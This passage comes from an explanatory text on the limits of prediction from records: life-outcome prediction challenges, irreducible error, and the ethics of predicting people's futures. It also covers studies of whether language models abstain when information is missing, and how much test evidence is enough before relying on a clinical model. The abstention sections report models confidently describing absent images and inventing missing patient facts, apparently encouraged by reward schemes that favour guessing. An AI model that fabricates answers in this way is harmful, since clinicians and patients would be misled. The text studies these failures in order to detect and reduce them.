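Teams received these outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers used families from the other half to score the predictions. The score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the training average for everyone:

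R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0.

None of the 160 teams with valid entries predicted the outcomes well. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. The organisers also tried a simple regression with four variables an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others.

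Inputs can be useful even when R² is low. In the earlier clinic example, 20% of older patients and 3.3% of younger ones were ill. Age group had an R² of only 0.07, but using it to decide whom to test reduced total harm by nearly half. R² is also hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes when one is more common than the other. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that in the Challenge's training data, the rate was 23% for job training and 6% for eviction.

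### Irreducible error and learning error

Researchers disagreed about why the results were poor. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three of the proposed explanations: scientists understand child development less well than they thought, the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or a sample of a few thousand families is too small for machine learning.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide prediction error into two parts. X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the model's prediction. E(Y|X) is the average outcome among everyone with the same inputs, and Var(Y|X) is how much their outcomes vary around that average. Then:

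expected squared error = average of Var(Y|X) + average of (f(X) − E(Y|X))²

The first part is the irreducible error, measured here in squared errors rather than wrong answers. The second part is the *learning error*, which arises because the model's predictions differ from the right average for each kind of person. Suppose a model for the clinic ignores age and predicts a 10% risk for everyone. Its average squared error is 0.090, of which 0.083 is irreducible and 0.007 is learning error, the most that even a perfect model could remove.

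To find out where the irreducible error came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, so the questions were less likely to steer families towards an explanation.

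The study found three sources of irreducible error. The first was events after age 9, when the inputs end. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and she began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his average that term was 1.75.

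The second source was facts the survey could have recorded but didn't. An elderly neighbour made sure Lola was ready for school, and her grandparents provided an address near a better one. Her average was 3.75, but the prediction was 3.04. The third source was coarse measurement. Hennessey answered that she felt "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest option on the form, but it hardly described a home with physical fights and calls to the police.

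These stories can't show how much of the error each source caused, and with hindsight a family can usually find a reason for bad grades. It may be more informative that the interviews did not point to a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and that each child seemed to need a different question.

"Collect more data" is therefore ambiguous advice. Adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but it may increase learning error because the model must learn more possible patterns from the same number of families. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only effects of single variables and pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 effects from 2,121 training cases.

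### More outcomes, more people and newer models

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and its organisers might have picked unusually difficult ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, 2026). The median R² was 0.03. For each outcome, they also fitted a regression with a single variable chosen by software, and the best procedure improved on its R² by a median of only 0.01.

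Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² reached 0.53 for household income and 0.62 for the child's height, so the same records can be weak for one target and fairly strong for another. A good prediction may also need very little of the data. For height, a regression with only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the best procedure. These results are provisional because the researchers have so far used only half of the families, keeping the other half for a final check. They also used only established methods.

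A Dutch competition tested whether data on far more people and newer methods would improve predictions. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). One dataset was a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other was the national registers of taxes, jobs, education, housing and family ties, with about 4 million people for training.

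The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened (precision) and the share of actual births that the model predicted (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, partner, children and education only | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated plans to have children only | Not recorded | 0.64 |
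| Language model trained further on life histories | 0.57 | Not tried |
| Transformer trained on sequences of life events | 0.57 | Not tried |
| Best model, built from decision trees | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The survey scores are slightly inflated because births were more common in the survey (22%) than in the registers (15%). Adjusting for this lowered the best survey score to between 0.63 and 0.68. When the organisers compared the best model from each dataset on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error, although it was trained on about a thousand people instead of 4 million.

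Other language models might do better than the one that scored 0.57. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on survey histories written out as text. They hope that the model's earlier training can make up for the small number of people in most surveys. That could reduce learning error, but the model would still have no information that Bella's father was going to die.

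### Four signs that the inputs are the problem

A *learning curve* shows how a model's score changes as developers train it on more cases. The best Dutch register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample about as small as the survey and 0.59 when trained on the full data, with little improvement after the first 100,000 people. The survey model's improvement slowed after about 1,000 people. A flat curve is good evidence that more cases of the same kind won't help that model, but another model might use the same inputs better. In the earlier example of two clinics and two cameras, a model that can only add up the separate effects of clinic and camera would do no better than chance, however many photographs it was trained on, even though clinic and camera together determine the label in every case.

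Developers can also add a new kind of variable and see whether the score rises. If it does, the old inputs lacked useful information, provided the new variable would be available at the time of the decision and isn't a spurious cue. Sivak and colleagues removed people's stated plans to have children from two survey models. Both models did much worse, so nothing else in the survey could fully replace the plans, at least with so few people to train on. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available.

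A new variable can come from a different kind of data than survey answers or register entries. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes language models that used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognition and education, with results close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. A developer who only tried better algorithms on survey answers would not have discovered this. If a new variable doesn't improve the score, the result is less informative than an improvement would be, because the variable may repeat what the other inputs contain, and a different one might still help.

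The third sign is that different types of model make similar errors. In the Fragile Families Challenge, even the two most different entries made predictions that were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth. In the Dutch registers, the top five models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and combining the models brought no improvement. If the methods had failed for different reasons, we would expect their errors to differ more.

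But models' predictions can also agree because the models share a limitation. All the teams received the same records, and all of them may have failed to turn a long job history into a useful summary. If the models rely on the same shortcut, a high score and close agreement would both be misleading.

The fourth sign is disagreement among experts who see the same inputs. If two doctors disagree about 30% of the cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%. A model or a more skilled colleague might make fewer errors with the same inputs. Agreement doesn't prove that the inputs are good, either. If patients with a certain record have a 20% risk of illness, every competent doctor may answer "healthy", and they will all be wrong about one patient in five. Asking experts for a probability is therefore better than asking for a yes or no.

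### Estimating the irreducible error

Probabilities of this kind can give a direct estimate of the lowest possible error rate. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, propose putting such probabilities straight into the formula for the irreducible error given earlier, with c as the probability that a case is positive:

estimated irreducible error = average of min(c, 1 − c)

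In the clinic, 400 patients have c = 0.2 and 600 have c = 0.033. In both groups c is smaller than 1 − c, so the estimate is (400 × 0.2 + 600 × 0.033) / 1,000, or 10%. A hospital could use the formula with only a list of probabilities from its doctors, without a trained model or the inputs. If the probabilities are accurate, about 185 cases are enough to bring the estimate within 5 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

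Accurate probabilities are hard to get. Ishida and colleagues found that neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes the estimate too low. If a network gave the older patients a 5% risk and the younger ones 1%, the formula would give 2.6%, and the clinic might spend years looking for a model that cannot exist. If cautious doctors instead gave 35% and 10%, the formula would give 20%, and the clinic would think its inputs were twice as bad as they are.

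Random errors in the probabilities can also lower the estimate, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose a patient's true risk is 60%, and one doctor says 40% and another 80%. If c is the probability a doctor gives, the smaller of c and 1 − c is 0.4 for the first doctor and 0.2 for the second, which average 0.3 instead of the correct 0.4. This happens only when an error moves a probability across 50%. Ishida and colleagues correct for it by using a separate, reliable indication of which answer is more likely. If we know that this patient is more likely to be ill than healthy, we use 1 − c for both doctors, and 0.6 and 0.2 average 0.4.

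The people who supply the probabilities must also see the same inputs as the model. Ishida and colleagues tested their method on small photographs, using answers from about 50 people per image. One network's error rate was below the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. The researchers think the people were less certain than the original labels justified because they saw only tiny versions of the pictures, whereas the original labels came partly from the search terms used to find the pictures. When the researchers scored the network against labels drawn from these people's answers, its error rate equaled or slightly exceeded the estimate.

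If developers put a model's own probabilities into the formula, it gives only that model's error rate, even if the probabilities are well calibrated (for example, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk are ill). Suppose 10% of patients are ill and their records include a blood test that identifies every ill patient. A model that ignored the test and gave everyone a 10% risk would be well calibrated, and the formula would estimate a minimum error rate of 10%, although the true minimum is zero.

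*As good as it gets?* takes a different approach, which relies on any model having to give identical cases the same prediction. If two children with identical records have grade averages of 2 and 3, the model's two errors add up to at least 1, whatever it predicts. The method extends this to nearly identical cases by assuming that their predictions must be similar. It should work best with few variables, since hardly any family in the Challenge would closely match another on 12,942 of them.

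Sivak and colleagues estimated another kind of limit by simulating chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Even with perfect information about each person's age, partnership and firm intentions, a model would reach an F1 of only about 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey population, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best survey model scored 0.76, so chance in reproduction does not explain all of its errors. But the simulation doesn't show how much of the gap a better model could close, because the survey's inputs capture those facts imperfectly.

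None of these figures takes into account what the errors cost. For a decision, we can weight the two kinds of error in Ishida's formula:

lowest expected harm = average of min(c × cost of a missed case, (1 − c) × cost of a needless action)

For the clinic's follow-up test, this gives the same 500 units of harm as testing only the older patients, so no model based on age group can do better than that rule.

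A quicker sign of weak inputs is that predictions stay close to the average. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best model of lifespan had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions were between 76 and 82 years. If a well-calibrated model puts every patient on the same side of the threshold for acting, it can't change any decision, though a better model using the same inputs might.

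### Whether to act on weak predictions about people

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that some decisions about a person should not rest at all on machine-learning predictions of that person's future. For example, courts use COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The argument doesn't cover a model used to detect a fracture the patient already has.

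Wang and colleagues base their argument partly on a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages. They start from the reasons people give for buying these systems, which are that they are accurate, fair and efficient. On their website, they say that the same flaws recur across applications, are hard to fix by technical means and cancel out the promised benefits. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. In an earlier draft they called these systems "presumptively illegitimate", while in the published version they say that the systems fail on their own terms.

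The Fragile Families results support the doubts about accuracy, and Salganik and colleagues say the results should concern policymakers in criminal justice and child protection. But better accuracy would not answer the whole objection. The pneumonia model that ranked asthma patients as low-risk correctly predicted deaths under usual care, yet hospitals using it to decide whom to send home would still have chosen the wrong patients.

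People often defend weak models by saying that someone has to make these decisions anyway, and that people also predict badly. That can justify using a weak model when its mistakes do little harm. Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places for 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom will otherwise drop out. If it hands out the places at random, about 10 will go to pupils who need them. If a weak model would find 20 and teachers only 15, the school should use the model, because the other 80 pupils lose nothing by being tutored. But if an agency used an equally weak model to decide which 100 children to take from their parents, it would break up 80 families needlessly, and outperforming the current staff would not be enough to justify that.

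Bail is the best-known real case. According to Lundberg and colleagues, Kleinberg and others estimated in 2018 that replacing judges with a model could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by 40% without increasing crime, and could also reduce racial disparities. If so, even imperfect predictions could spare many people from jail. But the figure is an estimate, not an experimental result, and nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. It also compares the model only with judges' current decisions, not with other ways of jailing fewer people.

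The two positions are closer than they sound, because Wang and colleagues allow a developer to justify a system, and good evidence that the system treats people better than judges do could be part of that justification. The two sides still disagree about who has to produce the evidence and whether current practice is the right comparison.

Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers compare a complex model with both experts and a simple model before using it. The simple model is easy to overlook in debates about humans and machines. If four variables rank families nearly as well as 12,942, an agency that decides to use predictions can use just those four, and a parent challenging the result can see what it was based on.

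## Do language models notice when a case lacks the information they need?

A hospital may have good evidence that heart tracings are adequate for a certain diagnosis, but a particular patient's tracing may fail to upload. A search can also miss an important document, or nobody may have asked the patient about a symptom. These gaps are dangerous because language models can write a plausible answer even when information is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models usually described images that did not exist. A safer model would *abstain*, which means declining to answer or asking for more information instead of guessing.

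### Labelling a question and its documents

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds documents related to a question and passes them to a language model along with the question. When the answer is wrong, either the search missed something or the model misused what the search found. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate these causes by labelling each question's documents as sufficient or insufficient. Documents are sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

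For example, a document that says "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the document adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Software can label documents as sufficient or insufficient while a system is in use, because labeling them doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

The "sufficient" label has limits in medicine. If a laboratory files another patient's potassium result in a woman's chart, the chart is "sufficient" for determining her potassium level, but the answer will be wrong. A diagnosis also often remains uncertain when the record is complete, so a record can be enough to act on without containing a definitive answer.

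Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult cases, then tested how well language models could reproduce the labels. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Sufficient cases called insufficient | Insufficient cases called sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one example | 93% | 4 of 62 | 4 of 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 87% | 8 of 62 | 7 of 53 |
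| FLAMe, a smaller model | 88% | 4 of 62 | 10 of 53 |

The last column matters most for safety because it covers the cases in which the system would go ahead without the information it needs. FLAMe is cheaper than Gemini and about as accurate as Gemini is when given no example, but it labeled 19% of the insufficient cases as sufficient. It can read only short passages, so the researchers split the documents into pieces and counted them as sufficient if FLAMe rated any piece sufficient. Each extra piece is therefore another chance for FLAMe to wrongly rate an insufficient case as sufficient.

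### What models do when the documents fall short

Joren and colleagues used Gemini to label whether questions from three public tests came with documents sufficient to answer them. In one test, MuSiQue, 55.4% of the cases had insufficient documents, although the researchers had used only questions that the test's makers classed as answerable.

The leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of the cases that lacked enough information. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. In others, the model had learned the missing fact in training, or the labeller had made a mistake. In the remaining 38–65%, the models abstained or answered wrongly. Wrong answers were generally more common, especially when a question required combining several facts.

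That success rate is unlikely to carry over to questions about a patient. A model may have learned which actress starred in a film, but its training can't have included a patient's blood pressure from this morning.

Documents also made the models less likely to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
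| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is the intended effect of a search tool, because the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers to questions they would have declined without the documents. The researchers suggest that any related text may make a model more confident, even if the text doesn't answer the question.

Better search would not remove all the errors. In most of the comparisons, the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, even when the documents contained enough information.

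### Combining the label with the model's confidence

Answering only when the documents are sufficient can prevent errors, but it can also lose correct answers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions have sufficient documents, and a model gets 85% of those right and 45% of the other 400. If it answers everything, it gives 690 right answers and 310 wrong ones. If it answers only the 600, it gives 510 right answers and 90 wrong ones, which is 220 fewer errors but also 180 fewer correct answers.

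Joren and colleagues therefore combine the label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. They fit a simple statistical model to past answers, which in effect calculates:

log-odds that the answer is right = a + b × (stated confidence) + c × (1 if sufficient, 0 if not)

With invented values of a = −2, b = 3 and c = 1.5, an answer given with 80% confidence and sufficient documents has an 87% chance of being right. With insufficient documents, the chance is 60% at the same confidence and 70% at 95% confidence. A system that answers only when the chance is at least 75% would give the first answer and withhold the other two. A hospital can set a higher minimum than a website that recommends films.

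The researchers judged the method by comparing accuracy at each level of *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers. Adding the label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5% on one test when the model answered about 70% of the questions. On the same test, the label raised the accuracy of Gemma, a smaller model, by over 10% when Gemma answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label did not improve its accuracy, and c was zero.

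They also tried training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. The retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. One of them, Mistral 3, abstained more but also gave fewer correct answers.

### Questions that nobody could answer

In Joren's tests, a model could answer correctly without the documents. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested what models do when no definite answer would be justified. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about something nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

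The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by taking problems from existing tests and deleting everything before the final question. They kept the original versions too, so a model could not do well by abstaining every time. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Expressing uncertainty or adding a caveat counted as abstaining.

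Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with facts missing from the patient's case. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched people's 88% of the time. Errors at that rate could change the ranking of two models with similar scores, but they are too small to explain the gap between the two sets.

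Training models to reason made the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to work through problems step by step with the models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of the extra training. When the researchers let one reasoning model think for longer, it solved more answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The models often invented the missing fact and then calculated correctly from it.

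A likely reason is how such training rewards answers. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead lost 1 point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and abstaining would be better whenever the chance of being right was below 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect the rewards, and saw a similar decline after this kind of training in a third family of models, but they did not test other rewards.

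An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them abstain much more often on answerable questions. Adding one is an easy first step, but the wording needs testing, since Asadi and colleagues' instruction to rely on the visual evidence had the opposite effect.

The reasoning result comes from only two pairs of models, and the 20 models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old. Developers may have improved abstention since then, but Asadi and colleagues' tests give little reason to assume so, because newer versions of a model sometimes described missing images more often than older ones. A hospital has to test the exact version it plans to use, and test again after an update.

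### Testing whether a model asks for the right fact

A model can score well on an ordinary accuracy test without ever asking for missing information. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to recommend an antibiotic for bladder infections. The usual drug is unsafe in pregnancy, 5% of the patients are pregnant, and the records don't say which ones. A model that always recommends the usual drug will be right for 95% of patients. It could be right for all of them if it first asked each patient whether she is pregnant, but it would then score zero on a test that accepts only a drug name as an answer.

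A clinic can test for this with its own cases:

1. Choose complete cases in which specialists agree on the decision.
2. Make a copy of each case without a fact that could change the decision, such as whether the patient is pregnant.
3. Make another copy without a fact that could not, such as her occupation.
4. Give the model all three versions, and record whether it decides or asks, and what it asks for.

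Suppose a model is tested on 200 cases, each with and without an important fact. When the fact is missing, the model asks for it in 120 cases, asks for something else in 20 and makes a recommendation anyway in 60. By a broad measure like AbstentionBench's, it abstained in 70% of these cases, but it asked a useful question in only 60%. If it also asks for more information in 50 of the 200 complete cases, some of its questions may not be a response to missing information.

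Replies such as "consult a doctor if you are unsure" should not count as asking for the missing information. They would be just as appropriate if the case were complete, and they don't identify which fact is missing.

### Why confidence and a good explanation are not enough

In the bladder infection example, a model could give 95% confidence in the usual drug for every patient and be well calibrated, like the earlier model that gave everyone a 10% risk. But the 95% comes from how rare pregnancy is among these patients, and the model has no information about whether this patient is pregnant. A doctor can't tell from the number alone whether high confidence comes from strong evidence in the record or from the common answer usually being right.

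A model can also give a convincing explanation without having the information it needs. Asadi and colleagues asked two models to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, but did not attach the image. GPT-5 identified kidney and mentioned the kidney's small filters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle and described its branching fibres. Either explanation would look convincing to someone who saw only one of them. Another model, asked about a missing photograph of a crowd, reported exactly 98 people.

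Kirichenko and colleagues found that a reasoning model's working often expressed uncertainty even when its final answer did not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Software could check the working for doubts and hold back the answer if it finds any, but this would also raise false alarms, because some models have learned to question every step, including correct ones. A lack of doubts in the working doesn't show that the model had the information it needed, since a model can reason fluently from a fact it has made up.

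### Checking the fields and the documents first

The simplest check is to have ordinary software confirm that each required item is there before a case goes to the language model. For the dog's prednisone, the software would stop if the weight were missing. For an X-ray, it would confirm that the file opens, isn't blank, and has the right patient's number and a recent date.

The check should run immediately before the model receives the case. Asadi and colleagues point out that an image can upload successfully and then be lost when one program passes it to another. They add that the model's invented description of the missing image can then enter a report or influence other programs.

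Required fields work best when every case needs the same few facts. They are less useful for catching a question nobody asked, because the form may have no field for it. Each field should distinguish "no" from "not asked", or the model and the doctor may treat a blank as a "no".

A second language model can look for gaps that a fixed list would miss, as Joren's labeller does with documents. It is better for this model to list the facts the decision requires before it sees the record, and then look for each one. If it reads the record first, it may judge the record complete because the contents seem coherent.

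### Comparing answers with and without the evidence

Developers can also use the partial-input test to check each answer. If a model gives the same diagnosis with and without the heart tracing, it may not have used the tracing. Asadi and colleagues cite a companion study in which such a check reduced answers about absent images to zero.

AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026) describes the system, which has separate models for heart tracings, ultrasound and magnetic resonance scans, and a program that sends them questions and combines their answers. The program checks each answer in three steps:

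1. It rephrases the question three times and compares the replies.
2. It asks the question without the image, and flags the answer if the model is similarly confident.
3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the rephrased replies agree and how much the answer changes without the image. If the score is low, it refuses to answer or adds a warning.

AshleyLab reports that MARCUS never described an absent image, while GPT-5 did so in about 38% of tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 35%. According to Asadi and colleagues, the three heart models, when used alone, still invent findings about as often as the leading models do, so the protection comes from the checking program. Users can also run each heart model by itself, which presumably removes the protection.

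The zero needs some caution because it comes from the system's own developers, whose summary doesn't give the number of tests. Even zero failures in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The comparison is between a system with the check and rivals without it, so it doesn't show that the heart models are better than GPT-5 at noticing a missing image. The summary also omits how often MARCUS refuses to answer when the image is present, although Asadi and colleagues say that the check preserved its diagnostic accuracy. A missing image is also the easiest gap to find, since software can count the attachments.

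The check can also flag a good answer. If a patient's history mentions a long-standing irregular heartbeat, a model may name that rhythm with or without the tracing, even when the tracing clearly shows it. Matching answers are therefore only a reason for someone to look at the tracing. The check also takes longer, because each question needs at least four replies instead of one.

It can miss a different fault, which Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *ECG Mirage*, call confusion. They studied models that predict outcomes for emergency patients from written records and an electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They kept the text the same and gave the model either the patient's own ECG, the ECG of a patient with a different outcome, or none. With invented AUCs, the possible results look like this:

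| Patient's own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neglect: the ECG makes no difference |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Confusion: any ECG helps equally |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | The model uses the patient's own ECG |

In the second row, the model does better with an ECG than without one, but a stranger's ECG helps just as much, so the improvement can't come from anything specific to the patient. The model may do better because the input has the format it saw in training. A comparison only with and without the ECG would suggest that the model is reading it. Liang and colleagues report that models underuse ECGs in clinical prediction, and propose a form of extra training to reduce the problem.

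A hospital that has swapped images between past cases, as suggested earlier, can repeat the test on a sample of cases once the model is in use. For a single patient, the swap is informative only if the other ECG should lead to a different answer, which is why the researchers chose patients with different outcomes.

### Passing the case to a person

When a check finds a gap, the system can pass the case to a member of staff. This helps only if that person can get the missing information, as a nurse might by repeating the tracing or asking about pregnancy. A doctor who receives the same incomplete record and a message that the model declined to answer can only guess, so the message should state what is missing and why it matters.

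Sending staff too many referrals also does harm. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 cases a day, 50 of them with insufficient information, and its labeller makes errors at the same rates as the best one in Joren's test. It will correctly flag about 46 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 61 of the other 950. Staff will get about 107 referrals a day, more than half of them unnecessary, and may start approving them without checking. The labeller will also miss about four incomplete cases. With FLAMe's error rates, it would miss about nine.

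Those rates come from general-knowledge questions, so a clinic would have to measure its own. The number of unnecessary referrals depends heavily on how rare incomplete cases are. If 400 of the 1,000 cases were incomplete, the same labeller would flag about 409, and about nine in ten of those referrals would be justified.

A system that refers every case makes no errors of its own, so its error rate means little without the share of cases it decides. A clinic should also count how many complete cases the system declines and how long those patients wait. Waiting an hour for a missing test result may be harmless before a routine prescription but disastrous during a stroke. How readily the system should abstain therefore depends on the harm from delay as well as the harm from a wrong answer. In an emergency, staff may have to begin the safest available treatment while somebody finds the missing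 information.

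## How much evidence is enough when errors are costly?

If a system passes 100 tests without a failure, as in the example about MARCUS, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 cases a week would have about 30 failures a week. The calculation behind the 3% also shows how many cases a test needs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and a failure in one case makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The chance that it gets through one case is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

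(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no disasters in 60 operations can only rule out a rate above 5%.

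To show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, developers need about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one of those cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, or 1 in 630. They then need about 4,750 cases in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back down to 1 in 1,000.

Only cases in which the failure could happen count towards n. A model can miss a disease only in someone who has it, so if 10% of patients are ill, finding 3,000 ill patients takes about 30,000 patients. If 5% of patients are pregnant, bounding the failure rate for pregnant patients at 1 in 1,000 takes about 60,000 patients overall. A test on 3,000 patients would include only 150 who are pregnant, and if the model made no failures among them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%. Developers can avoid much of this extra testing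 by seeking out more patients from the group.

Repeated or similar cases count for less, because a system that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. A common approximation is:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases from each patient, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always fail together). Suppose developers test a model on 3,000 X-rays, ten from each of 300 patients. If r is 0.5, these count as about 545 independent cases, and the bound is 0.55% instead of 0.1%. A test with no errors gives no information about r, so it is safer to count patients than images. For the same reason, 3,000 answers from asking a language model 200 questions 15 times each count as only 200 cases. Testing more cases from one hospital also can't reveal a failure that only another hospital's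 scanner would cause.

An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, which can distort a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds may mislead when used in further calculations, and recommends using what is already known about the likely rate. Suppose a hospital's current procedure failed in 6 of 1,000 cases and a new model failed in none of 300. The data don't favour the current procedure, because its upper bound is about 1.2% and the model's is 1%. The model looks worse only if its upper bound is compared with the current procedure's estimated rate of 0.6%.

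*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticises such mixed comparisons, and adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If each of a system's three steps has passed all 300 of its tests, the 95% upper bound on each step's failure rate is 1%, and adding the bounds gives a total of 3%. But if each step really failed 1% of the time, all three would pass every test only about once in 8,000 attempts. The 95% upper bound on the sum of the three rates is 1%.

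### Whether the benefits outweigh the false alarms

Few diagnostic models have a clean record, and one that makes mistakes may still be worth using. Clinical researchers weigh its successes against its false alarms with a score called *net benefit*:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (ill patients the model flags), FP is the number of false positives (healthy patients it flags), and t is the action threshold, the risk above which acting is worthwhile. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the harm of a needless action divided by the harm of a missed case. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9, so nine needless tests cancel out the benefit of finding one ill patient.

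In the clinic that offers a follow-up test only to older patients, 80 of 1,000 patients are true positives and 320 are false positives. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.320/9, or about 0.044, which is equivalent to finding 44 ill patients per 1,000 without any needless tests. Testing everyone finds all 100 ill patients but also tests 900 healthy ones, so its net benefit is 0.100 − 0.900/9, or 0, the same as testing nobody.

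The comparison changes with the threshold:

| Threshold | Test older patients | Test everybody | Test nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.070 | 0.072 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.024 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.027 | −0.200 | 0 |

Testing everybody and testing nobody are easy policies to beat. Suppose the clinic's doctors already find 70 of the 100 ill patients, with 150 needless tests. Their net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.053, so replacing their judgement with the age rule would do harm even though the rule has a positive score.

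Estimating net benefit reliably also requires enough patients. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 0.044 runs from about 0.027 to 0.062. With 100, it runs from about −0.01 to 0.10, so the clinic could not rule out that the age rule is worse than testing nobody.

The formula assumes that staff act on every alert and that all missed cases are equally bad. Any fault in the test data also affects the result, so a model that benefits from leakage will get an inflated score. *TRIAGE* adds that a model's usefulness depends on whether it improves decisions without causing new problems, such as so many alerts that staff stop reading them. Old records can't show how staff will respond to alerts.

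### Running the model without acting on it

Developers can check how a model copes with live data before it affects anyone, in a *silent trial*. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, defines them as running a frozen system on live clinical data while its predictions stay invisible to clinicians. A silent trial has four steps:

1. Fix the model and its alert threshold.
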